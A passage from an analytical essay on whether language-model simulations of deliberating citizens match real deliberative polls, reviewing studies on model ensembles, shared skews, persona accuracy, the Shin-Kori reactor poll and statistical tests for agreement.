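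The six models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2, GLM-4.5-Air and Elephant Alpha, whose developer is undisclosed. Half the sessions included an authoritarian character called the Hegemon, and half allowed humans to enter the agents' virtual world. The 40 sessions produced 627 clauses, which the researchers sorted into 11 themes with the help of a language model from another family.

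About six themes appeared in all or most sessions. All 40 constitutions prohibited "digital slavery", 38 had rules on ending an agent's existence, and 35 on consent to modifying one. The emphasis varied by model. GLM devoted 50% of its clauses to cognitive autonomy and expression, compared with 12% for GPT-OSS. DeepSeek and Gemini each devoted about 20% to prohibitions and harm, compared with about 8% for Mistral and GLM. Of the 33 clauses that mentioned humans, Gemini wrote 18 and Mistral 9.

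The same persona could also become a different character when a different model played it. GLM's Hegemon voted against 94% of the provisions, while the Hegemons of Mistral and Elephant Alpha made cooperative proposals from the beginning and voted for every provision. A simulated public has the same weakness. If a model can't sustain a stubborn opponent of the road charge, it changes who is represented in the assembly as well as what the assembly concludes.

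Some of the common floor probably comes from the procedure. The instructions required negative rights, positive rights, protection for vulnerable groups, and obligations with red lines. The software loaded the characters in alphabetical order, so the digital rights expert proposed first in every session. The expert supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a character, while most of the other characters supplied about 15% each. Swapping models won't expose a quirk like this, because it can push every model the same way.

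There are too few repetitions to distinguish differences between models from random variation between runs with confidence. Four models ran each of the four conditions twice, and GLM and Elephant Alpha ran each once. The Hegemon made no detectable difference to the themes, so it is reasonable to treat a model's sessions as approximate repetitions. That gives eight sessions for each of the four models and four each for GLM and Elephant Alpha. Ricaud and Galushko call each model's profile reproducible, but they report no test of whether sessions from different models differ more than sessions from the same model.

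The number of clauses overstates the precision of these comparisons, because one secretary writes all the clauses in a constitution, about 16 on average. If clauses from the same session are so alike that four carry only as much information as one independent clause, the gap between 50% and 12% is about 2.7 standard errors, and the gap between 20% and 8% is about 1.4. The larger gap would be persuasive if the researchers had chosen it in advance, but they picked it from 165 possible comparisons (11 themes for 15 pairs of models). If sessions of the same model vary less than this assumes, the evidence is much stronger. The data are public, so other researchers could settle the matter by shuffling the model labels among the 40 sessions many times and counting how often the shuffled profiles differ as much as the real ones.

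### Averaging separate simulations

When the models disagree, a designer can choose one of them or use them all. The simplest ensemble has each model simulate the whole assembly separately and then averages the results. Running the models separately lets the designer see how widely their results vary. Using them all also protects against choosing a poor model, because without human data nobody knows which is best.

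How much the average improves on a single model depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of *k* models has an error on each question, and that these errors all have the variance σ² across questions. Suppose also that the errors of any two models have the correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The sum of the errors then has *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by *k* to get the average divides its variance by *k*²:

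**variance of the average error = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] ÷ k² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]**

With six models and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is σ² × (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 6), or 0.67σ². If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ² ÷ *k*, so the six models reduce it only as much as 1.5 independent ones would (1 ÷ 0.67 = 1.5). Adding more models shrinks the second term but not the first, so the variance never falls below 0.6σ².

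| Correlation between errors | Independent models that 3 models are worth | Independent models that 6 models are worth | Limit as models are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The correlation for real models has to be estimated from questions on which the human result is known. The formula also assumes that the correlation is the same for every pair of models, although models from one developer are likely to be more alike. The city estimated a variance of 42 between developers and 5 between models from the same developer. With those figures, the model-specific skew of an average of six models has a variance of about 43 if all six come from one developer, about 15 if two come from each of three developers, and about 8 if each comes from a different developer. Adding a model from a new developer therefore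 reduces the variance far more than adding another from a developer already included. These figures may overstate the benefit, since Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models had similar preferences across model families.

Averaging does not reduce a constant skew that all the models share. If every model overstates support by 10 points on every question, the average of six models' errors still contains the full 10 points. The formula covers only the part of the error that varies. The correlation does not capture the constant part either, because it measures how errors vary around their means, so models with uncorrelated errors could all be 10 points too high on average.

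Suppose the varying part has a standard deviation of 6 points and a correlation of 0.6 between models. The root-mean-square error is √(10² + 36) = 11.7 points for a single model and √(10² + 24) = 11.1 points for six pooled models. The extra models reduce the error by just over half a point, and their closer agreement might make the city more confident in the wrong answer.

### Mixing models in one discussion

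A mixed ensemble assigns different models to different agents and lets them talk to each other, which exposes agents to arguments their own model would seldom produce. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured empathetic dialogue. Ricaud and Galushko suggest that combining models could let one compensate for another's blind spots, at a higher cost.

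Models in a mixed discussion do not necessarily have equal influence. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, models debated 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, Gemini changed its first verdict in 41.2% of the dilemmas and GPT-4.1 in 0.6%. GPT-4.1 had initially cleared the person of blame in 84.9% of cases, compared with about half for Gemini. When the two models resolved a disagreement, they therefore usually settled on GPT-4.1's original verdict, and someone who saw only the final agreement would have wrongly concluded that both models had shifted.

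When the models spoke in turn, however, both GPT-4.1 and Gemini readily followed earlier speakers, and the speaking order strongly affected their verdicts. The discussion rules therefore affect how much influence each model has. Two designers could mix the same models in equal numbers but give them very different weights by choosing different rules.

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, measured inequality in the comments agents received in a simulated social network. Across 214 simulations, they rotated five open models from different developers among personas from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, so that the same persona ran on different models. In networks of two or three models, agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments. With two models in the network, the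 model accounted for 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and the persona for 8.6%. With four, the model's share rose to 31.7% and the persona's fell to 5.6%.

Comments measure attention, not agreement, so these figures do not show that gpt-oss-20b changed anyone's position. But in a deliberation, an argument that attracts more replies probably has more chance to affect the vote. gpt-oss-20b's advantage also depended on a rule that stopped any model from posting much more than its share. Without the rule, GLM-4 wrote 74–83% of the posts and, in a three-model network, attracted the most engagement. A mixed assembly therefore needs equal speaking time, so that no model dominates by posting more than the others.

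A discussion that mixes models also needs to rotate them among the roles. If one model speaks for all the drivers and another for all the cyclists, a difference between the models will look like a difference between drivers and cyclists. Even with rotation, a mixed discussion gives the city only one result per run, so the outcome doesn't directly show how much the models differ. Separate simulations are better for measuring the skew, while mixing is more useful for producing a wide range of arguments.

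### Keeping only what all models conclude

A cautious designer might keep only the conclusions that every model reaches. This rule removes conclusions that depend on a single model's peculiarities, and it is appealing when acting on a wrong conclusion would do more harm than having none. It resembles Yudkowsky's proposal to act mainly where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

Keeping only what all the models agree on may leave little. If six models were each correct 90% of the time, independently of one another, all six would be correct on only 53% of questions. The excluded questions will often be the contested ones, on which the city most wanted help. The common floor of Ricaud and Galushko's constitutions covered only 11 of 50 detailed subjects, and a designer who kept nothing else would lose most of what made the drafts interesting.

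Agreement among all the models also doesn't rule out a skew they share. Models A, B and C all predicted majority support for the road charge, but it did not get majority support in the real assembly.

### A council of models and human judgements

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared a pool of models with human answers. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, reworded them so that models would be less likely to recognise them, and recorded what share of commenters found the person's behaviour acceptable. They then asked ten models for as many judgements of each dilemma as the commenters had given, about 32 on average. They also tested a "model council", which took each judgement from a model chosen at random from the pool. The models did not discuss the dilemmas with each other, so the council resembles an average of separate simulations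 rather than a mixed debate.

The council came closest to the human distributions, with a mean difference of 0.22, or 22 percentage points. The paper's text gives 0.28 for the Claude models, although its detailed results list 0.29 for two of them and 0.33 for the third. The council's lead over the best single models was smaller, with OpenAI's o1 at 0.23, o3-mini at 0.24 and GPT-4o-mini at 0.25. These results come from the more random of two temperature settings. At the less random setting, the council and o1 tied at 0.29.

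The council's one-point advantage over o1 is slight and might not carry over to other dilemmas. The council did clearly better than the average of its ten members (0.29). Some advantage of this kind is guaranteed, apart from chance variation, because the pooled share cannot be further from the human share than the members are on average. It is still useful in practice, because a designer without human data could not have known that o1 was the best of the ten and, choosing at random, would have expected 0.29.

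Pooling the ten models reduced the mean difference by about a quarter. It would have reduced the typical error by about two thirds if the models' errors had been independent and had averaged zero. Some of the remaining difference is sampling noise, since two random groups of 32 people from the same evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average. But on the dilemmas where commenters were most divided, the council was still off by about 30 points. Where people were split, even the best models often gave one verdict almost every time, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

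Russo and colleagues used another method to reduce the mean difference much further, from 22 points to 8. They prompted a model with sets of moral values sampled from commenters' own explanations for similar dilemmas. These value profiles came from the same collection of comments as the human judgements, so the method had information about this particular group that the council lacked.

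## The case for comparing with real deliberating groups

A simulation is supposed to match the result that real people reach, so only a human baseline can expose a skew that all the models share. To get that baseline for the road charge, the invented city has to convene an assembly or find one that has already met.

Comparing simulations with real deliberating groups works with closed models, needs no neutral point, and doesn't require researchers to suspect a particular fault in advance. If a one-sided briefing distorted every simulation in the same way, a city using the simulations might notice only because real residents ended up less favourable than the simulated ones. The comparison can reveal such a gap, but whether the models' values caused it is a further question.

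Deliberative polls are a convenient source of results from real deliberating groups. The organisers survey a sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of them, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws on four of the largest US polls from 2019 to 2023. Their subjects include democratic reform, climate policy and AI chatbots, so researchers can often use existing results instead of paying for a new deliberation.

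### What has to match

The comparison is informative only if the people and the agents have similar backgrounds and do the same task. If the assembly has more pensioners than the simulation, part of the difference in results will reflect age. The closest match comes from giving each agent the recorded profile of one real participant. Both groups should also receive the same information and answer the same questions, in the same words and at the same stages.

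The measurements have to match too, and using the same scoring code doesn't guarantee it. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, simulated 100 online discussions in which small groups had tried to solve a logic puzzle. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message. The share of human groups that ended in full agreement is 24% if silent members' last recorded answers count, and 57% if only people who posted count. Simulated agents almost always speak, and the software always makes them give a final answer, so someone comparing the two carelessly would blame the model for a difference in record-keeping.

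Starting opinions, changes and final opinions need separate checks. Suppose that 38% of the city's assembly supports the charge before deliberating and 48% afterwards.

| Invented example | Support before | Support after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real assembly | 38% | 48% | +10 |
| Simulation 1 | 60% | 48% | −12 |
| Simulation 2 | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Simulation 3 | 38% | 38% | 0 |

Each simulation passes exactly one of the three checks. Someone who looked only at final opinions would choose simulation 1, although its agents' support for the charge fell while the residents' support rose. Its final opinions match the residents' by coincidence, which gives little reason to trust it on the next question. Even a correct average change can hide errors, since half the agents may have moved up and half down when hardly any real participants moved. Checking for this requires records of the same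 individuals' opinions before and after deliberation.

### Korean personas before any discussion

Chaemin Jang and colleagues checked the stages one by one in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They began with 640 Korean personas, four for every combination of sex, age group, education and region, each with a short life story. Each persona chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions drawn from national surveys of 3,008 and 2,800 people. The main simulating model was OpenAI's GPT-6-sol.

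Across demographic groups, the share of personas choosing the first position differed from the public's by 29 percentage points on average. Nearly all the personas preferred more flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of the people surveyed. Only 11% of the personas preferred tax breaks for families to cash support, compared with 56% of people. The personas split fairly evenly on just one question, whether to protect the environment through tougher penalties or voluntary efforts.

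The personas were no more accurate about differences between groups. In the researchers' 110 comparisons, such as whether women were more supportive than men, the personas matched the direction of the human difference in 49 and reversed it in 51, with ten ties. Among the 39 human differences of more than five points, they matched 14 and reversed 19. The personas were also too alike: on the three questions with individual-level data, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 4–8% of the time, compared with 46–47% for two such personas.

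Jang and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. With no persona at all, GPT-6-sol was off by 41 points per question. Adding four demographic attributes reduced this to 30, and adding the life story left it at 31. The question format doesn't seem to explain the gap. The people had ranked between five and nine options on most items while the personas chose between two, but the gap was about the same when the researchers gave the personas the original questionnaire and scored it in the same way. American personas differed from Pew Research Center surveys by 33 points.

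The model's default position alone doesn't explain these errors. GPT-6-sol chose adapting to climate change over speeding up the energy transition 1% of the time without a persona and 97% of the time with full personas. The human figure was 70%, so the personas made the model overshoot the public's preference for adaptation.

### Deliberating alone

For the next stage, Jang and colleagues put six personas in each room, three for each position, and had every agent speak once per round for three rounds. A private survey before the debate and after each round recorded where the agents stood. Between 35% and 50% of them changed position, and on six of seven questions the even split turned into a clear majority. (On the eighth, too few personas held one of the positions to fill a room.)

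To test whether the agents had persuaded each other, the researchers repeated the runs as sealed monologues, in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns. Persuasion should have made the results differ, but the monologues ended in nearly the same place as the debates. On whether to put the environment before economic growth, an average of 5.7 of the six GPT-6-sol agents chose the environment after both debates and monologues. The largest difference was on environmental penalties, which had an average of 2.5 supporters after a debate and 1.95 after a monologue. For five of the six models tested, the average difference across questions was reliably smaller than half an agent per room.

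Other agents did have some influence. Individual GPT-6-sol rooms differed more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue, by about a third of an agent. But most of the movement evidently came from the agents' own words. When the researchers repeated the survey without letting anyone speak, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. When they added one line to the first speaking prompt reminding the agent which side it supported, almost no GPT-6-sol agents changed sides. Among the other five models, the share that did ranged from 1% to 27%. One line in a prompt can therefore determine whether a simulated public appears willing to change its mind.

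Reading the transcripts would not have exposed the problem. Two other language models scored the monologues at least as highly as the debates on justification, respect and concern for the common good. Debates in which nobody changed position also scored well.

The study did not run the sealed monologue with people, who may also change their minds when they have to write out their reasons three times. The control shows that these agents mostly didn't need each other to change their minds, which is a serious fault in a simulation of discussion, but it doesn't show how much real participants need each other. Debates that started with everyone on one side also tended to end where the balanced ones did. On five of seven questions, the population's view lay outside the range of these endpoints.

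### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017, 471 South Korean citizens took part in a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed them before giving them any information, again after presentations and study materials, and a final time after a three-day deliberative session.

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents for each of six models, using real respondents' records from the first survey. They sampled the records to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent's persona gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and debated in 83 groups of six. The table gives the resume share, the percentage in favour of resuming among those who chose a side.

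| Resume share (%) | Before information | After information | After deliberation | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

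All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, but the real panel favoured resuming it. A government that relied on any or all of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The models developed a shared skew after they received information. Beforehand, the six models averaged 54.8%, only 2.2 points below the panel, because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Their average was 13.8 points below the panel after the summaries and 17.7 points below after the debates. Meanwhile, the distance between the highest and lowest model shrank from 60 points to less than 19. Without the human figures, an observer would have seen the models converge but not that their average was moving away from the panel.

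Qwen's results show why the stages need separate checks. After the summaries, its agents were within about two points of the panel, but they had fallen almost 28 points from their starting position to get there, while the panel had risen slightly.

The resume share also makes the panel look more settled than it was, because it leaves out undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming grew from about 37% to 57% and support for halting from about 28% to 40%. Roughly a third of the citizens made up their minds, and they split between the two options in similar proportions to those who had already decided. When the agents could also answer "undecided", between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model, and between 0% and 27% did so after the debates.

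Where two demographic or political groups differed by more than five points in the first survey, the agents correctly identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. They did far better here than in the national surveys, perhaps because these personas included party affiliation. But the simulated support levels within groups were off by an average of 10 to 32 points.

#### Who makes the argument

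Jang and colleagues also tested how agents respond to their peers. They gave each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the stated source: another participant, an expert, the agent's own previous turn, or none.

| Agents who switched sides (%) | Own previous turn | No source | Expert | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93 | 75 | 34 | 18 |
| GPT-6-luna | 92 | 91 | 76 | 57 |
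| GPT-4.1-mini | 91 | 43 | 42 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83 | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 81 | 36 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 85 | 42 | 16 | 11 |

This fits the results of the sealed monologues. Agents follow what they believe they have said themselves and largely discount what others say. Real people might also discount a stranger's argument, and the study has no human data for this test. The test is therefore better at explaining the simulation's behaviour than at measuring how unrealistic that behaviour is.

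#### Whether the models remembered the result

If a poll is old, models may have read about it. When asked without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. The researchers therefore repeated the simulation with a fictional plant called Garam, replacing most of the place names and removing the date.

No model ended more than two points closer to the panel, and three ended further away. The share of GPT-6-luna agents who favored resuming at the end fell from 45.0% to 18.7%. Memory of the outcome therefore can't explain the original errors, since it should have pulled the agents toward resuming. It may even have brought those three models' original results closer to the panel's. But the agents were also no longer told the real plant's name and location, which could affect a Korean citizen's opinion for other reasons.

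#### Where the match was incomplete

The real session lasted three days and included expert presentations, questions and answers, and moderators. The agents read a summary of about 340 Korean characters for each side and spoke three times. Some of the gap could come from this thinner discussion. It can't explain the errors in the survey that people and agents answered before receiving any information, but it makes the later stages harder to interpret. The researchers also wrote the summaries themselves, and if these made the case for halting sound stronger than the official materials did, all six models would have moved in the same direction.

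Five attributes are also little information about a person. A 52-year-old shopkeeper from Busan has reasons for her view of nuclear power that her age, occupation and party don't reveal. Giving the agents their respondents' original answers brought the final shares in favour of resuming construction closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents then took the side stated in those answers. The organisers did not release individual records from the later surveys, so the researchers could compare only the distribution of opinions at each stage. They could not check whether the agents who changed their minds represented the people who did.

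### Changes of opinion among American voters

America in One Room, a deliberative poll of 526 registered US voters in 2019, does have individual records from before and after deliberation. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used these records to test changes of opinion in five models, most of them older than those in the Shin-Kori test. Each persona had 13 attributes of a real participant and answered the questions with and without a briefing, without seeing its earlier answers.

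The most revealing results come from five questions about supporters of the opposing party, such as whether they think clearly, all answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The real participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points. GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed. The personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B became less hostile by between 1.04 and 1.42 points, much more than the real participants did.

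Wali and Tayyab then replaced the political briefing with Wikipedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. The personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile. For Gemini, this was more than half of the change seen with the political briefing. Any before-and-after comparison should include such a control, because otherwise researchers may mistake a reaction to extra text for a reaction to its content.

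The human participants had also discussed the issues in moderated groups and heard competing experts, while the personas in the main test only read. Adding messages from other agents brought GPT-5.1 closer to the human change, from +0.50 to +0.17, but Gemini's change grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change. Leaving out parts of the real event is therefore not the only problem with the simulations.

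### How readily groups agree

We can learn little from polls of large panels about what happens within a small group. Shao simulated discussions of the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which participants see four cards and decide which ones to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. These discussions are useful for studying small groups because the puzzle has a correct answer. Each agent started from the answer one real participant had given before the discussion.

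Of the 45 human groups in which every person had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. The simulated groups did so 85% of the time with DeepSeek V4 Flash in its chat mode and 96% of the time in its reasoning mode. Their agreement did not depend on finding the solution. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "candle", nearly all the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

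Hiding the other agents' messages had a very different effect from the one in the Korean debates. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, which shows that these agents strongly influenced one another. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%. How much simulated agents' conclusions depend on one another's messages thus varies with the task and the model's settings. The direction of the error may vary too. In a small exploratory test based on a Japanese classroom discussion of AI in hiring, with only 20 people, the agents changed their opinions less than the people did.

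For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set of discussions on contested opinions. After removing incomplete or off-topic sessions, they had 2,788 US residents in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 topics, from euthanasia to astrology. Everyone talked to each of the other three in turn and privately rated their agreement on a six-point scale before and after. The spread of private opinions within a group (its standard deviation) fell by 0.10 points on average. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B simulated the same people, the spread fell by 0.34 points.

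### Where simulation came closer

Chuang and colleagues reduced this excess by training the Llama model to predict what participants had actually written. In groups the model had not seen, the spread of private opinions now fell by 0.06 points, much closer to the drop of 0.10 among human participants. Similar training improved two other small models, and the improvement carried over to new topics. These results are encouraging for Leike's proposal, which would also train a model on recorded deliberations. But the agents still made errors in how individuals changed their minds, and the simulation remained less accurate when agents responded to each other's generated messages instead of the real ones.

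The best match is *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), which used data from groups of three to five people in the UK who wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained models to write the criticisms on each participant's behalf and tested them on 462 people and a set of questions that were not in the training data.

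When criticisms written by the trained models replaced everyone's own, another language model estimated that the participants would find the revised statements nearly as acceptable as the ones based on real criticisms. Untrained models did clearly worse by the same measure. No participant judged the new statements. The task was also much easier than simulating a full deliberation, because the participants had already written their opinions on the same question and the models did not have to guess where anyone stood. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so an occasional bad imitation did little harm.

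Both successful simulations used recordings of real people deliberating and started each agent with the opinion of the person it represented. The Korean personas had neither. This difference suggests that researchers should not generalise from off-the-shelf personas to every design, though it doesn't prove that training on human data would have fixed the Shin-Kori simulation.

### Sampling error in the human group

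A human baseline is an estimate if the city wants to know what its residents in general would conclude. Suppose the real assembly has 100 randomly chosen members, of whom 48% support the road charge. The standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 100), or 5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 9.8 points. The shared skew, measured at 10 points, could then be anywhere from almost 0 to nearly 20 points.

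The real uncertainty is probably greater, because people who deliberate together influence each other. If the members sit at tables of ten and opinions at the same table have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. The margin of error grows to 13.5 points, and the city can no longer be confident that there is any skew. Several separate groups are therefore more informative than one big one, because researchers can see how much the result varies between groups.

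Ratios are especially unreliable when the human change is small. The 95% interval for the change in hostility among the American voters runs from −0.33 to −0.09. Gemini clearly overstated the fall in hostility, but its change of −1.36 could be anywhere from about four to about fifteen times the human change.

Sampling error can't explain the gap between the Shin-Kori simulations and the panel. The closest final result, from GPT-4.1-mini, was 10.1 points below the panel's, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 15.4 points below.

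### Testing for a match

Finding no significant difference between a simulation and a human group does not show that they match. A significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero, and a small or noisy sample rarely does. Comparing the simulation with fewer people would therefore make it more likely to pass.

DeepSeek V3's personas, for example, hardly changed their views of the opposing party, but the difference from the real participants was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.051). This result doesn't show that DeepSeek simulated a change of opinion correctly. Similarly, before receiving any information, Claude-Haiku-5.5's agents were 5.6 points below the Shin-Kori panel, with a 95% interval from 11.6 points below to 0.3 above. That interval is compatible with both a perfect match and an error of 11 points.

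An equivalence test assumes that the simulation differs too much from the real groups unless the data show otherwise. The researchers first choose the largest difference they would accept, say 5 points. They then run two tests, one to rule out a difference of +5 or more and the other to rule out a difference of −5 or less. The simulation passes only if the data rule out both. With each test at the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5.

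A typical citizens' assembly can reveal a large error in a simulation, but it is too small to show that the simulation is accurate to within 5 points. With 100 assembly members, the 90% margin is about 8.2 points, so the city couldn't confirm a match that close even if the simulation produced exactly the same percentage. It would need at least 271 people. To have an 80% chance of confirming the match when the simulation is accurate, it would need about 860, and more if people at the same table influence each other.

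Shao used an equivalence test to compare how often human and simulated groups became less accurate through discussion. This happened in 4.0% of the human groups, and the rate in the chat-mode simulations differed by 0.3 percentage points. The simulations passed the test with a margin of 5 points, but the result was inconclusive with a margin of 3. A 5-point margin is generous for such a rare event, because a simulation in which no group became less accurate would differ from the human rate by only 4 points.

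In five of six models, the sealed monologues passed a similar test of equivalence with the debates, with a margin of half an agent per room, or about 8 percentage points in a room of six. The margin applies to the average across questions, where positive and negative differences can cancel out, so debates and monologues could still differ by more than that on a single question. GPT-6-sol's debates, for example, ended with 0.55 more supporters than its monologues on environmental penalties and 0.25 fewer on childcare.

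Averaging the absolute gaps avoids this cancellation, but sampling error alone makes every gap look larger than zero. With 100 people per question and opinion near an even split, a perfect simulation would still show a mean absolute gap of about 4 points. Researchers can estimate the gap due to sampling error by comparing two samples of people. For the three-way answers after the Shin-Kori deliberation (resume, halt or undecided), Jang and colleagues calculated what share of answers would have to change for two distributions to match. That share was 3% for two samples from the same distribution and between 13% and 29% when the simulated debates were compared with the panel.

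## Whether agreement between models shows that their values played no part

In the invented city, models A, B and C all predict a majority for the road charge, at 62%, 58% and 54%. Suppose the models come from different developers and the city hasn't convened a real assembly. All three simulations used the same question and personas, but the models also have a lot in common, so the city could be wrong to attribute the majority to the question and personas alone.

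### Two explanations for the same agreement

The case for trusting agreement between models is that separate developers are unlikely to make the same mistake. They select their own training text, hire their own people to rate answers, and write their own rules for how a model should behave. If the simulations mostly reflected each model's own values, their outcomes would tend to differ.

On questions with known answers, agreement between models can be a good sign that the answer is correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of models that answered 198 problems in biology, chemistry and physics. The whole panel agreed on a wrong answer on only six of them.

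Models may agree because they share values, since developers train them on much of the same public internet and then tune them toward similar ideas of a helpful answer. Of the six apparent shared errors in *LLMs as a Jury*, two turned out not to be genuine, and the other four came from a convention or rule of thumb that the models had in common, such as reporting an enthalpy per mole. Those four came to light because the questions had an answer key, which doesn't exist for a deliberation about the road charge.

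Both arguments are partly right, because agreement makes some explanations much less likely but barely changes how likely others are. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the city starts by treating three explanations as equally likely.

| What decides the simulated result | Chance that the models would agree | Probability before seeing agreement | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
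| The question and the personas | 90% | 33% | 50% |
| A leaning that all the models share | 80% | 33% | 44% |
| Each model's separate leanings | 10% | 33% | 6% |

Agreement between the models nearly rules out leanings that differ from model to model as the explanation for the result. But it barely helps the city tell whether the result comes from the question itself or from a leaning the models share, because either would make them agree.

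### Why adding models cannot settle it

The limit follows from splitting the outcome into four parts. For any model, the simulated outcome is the human result plus the shared skew, the model-specific skew and the run noise. Now add any number *c* to the human result and subtract it from the shared skew:

**(human result + c) + (shared skew − c) + model-specific skew + run noise = the same outcome**

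The model-specific skew doesn't change, because it measures a model's distance from the average of the models and not from people. Every run of every model therefore gives the same percentage as before, whatever the value of *c*. Three very different assemblies would all fit the city's results:

| Human result | Shared skew | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | +10 | 62% | 58% | 54% |
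| 58% | 0 | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| 70% | −12 | 62% | 58% | 54% |

More runs reduce the noise, and more models make the average more precise. But that average estimates the sum of the human result and the shared skew, so more precision doesn't help separate them. The city knows only that the human result must lie between 0 and 100 percent, so the shared skew could be anywhere from −42 to +58 points.

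To narrow this range, the city needs more than comparisons between models. It could convene a real assembly, or measure the models' shared skew on earlier questions that real groups had deliberated on. The second approach requires assuming that the models are about as far off on road charges as they were on, say, housing.

### How often models make the same mistakes

A large shared skew is more plausible if the models are alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Good models often agree because they are right, so the researchers looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, each question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The real pairs agreed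 about 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Using models from different developers did little to prevent this. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and accuracy mattered much more. The regression coefficients imply agreement of about 74% for two models from different developers that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A developer's name can also be a poor guide to a model's origins. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

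Random choice is a low standard, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong answer attracted 75% of all mistakes and the other two 12.5% each, two independent models would give the same wrong answer on 59% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and that some questions are harder than others.

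In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested forecasts instead. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The errors of each pair of models were correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. For comparison, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

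These correlations probably overstate how alike the models' judgements are. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so the same outcome enters every model's error on a question. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that two forecasters each say 50% plus or minus an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcome adds 0.25 to the variance of both forecasters' errors, and each forecaster's random variation adds 0.04. The correlation between their errors is 0.25 ÷ 0.29 = 0.86, higher than for any pair of models, although the forecasters' judgements are independent. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions.

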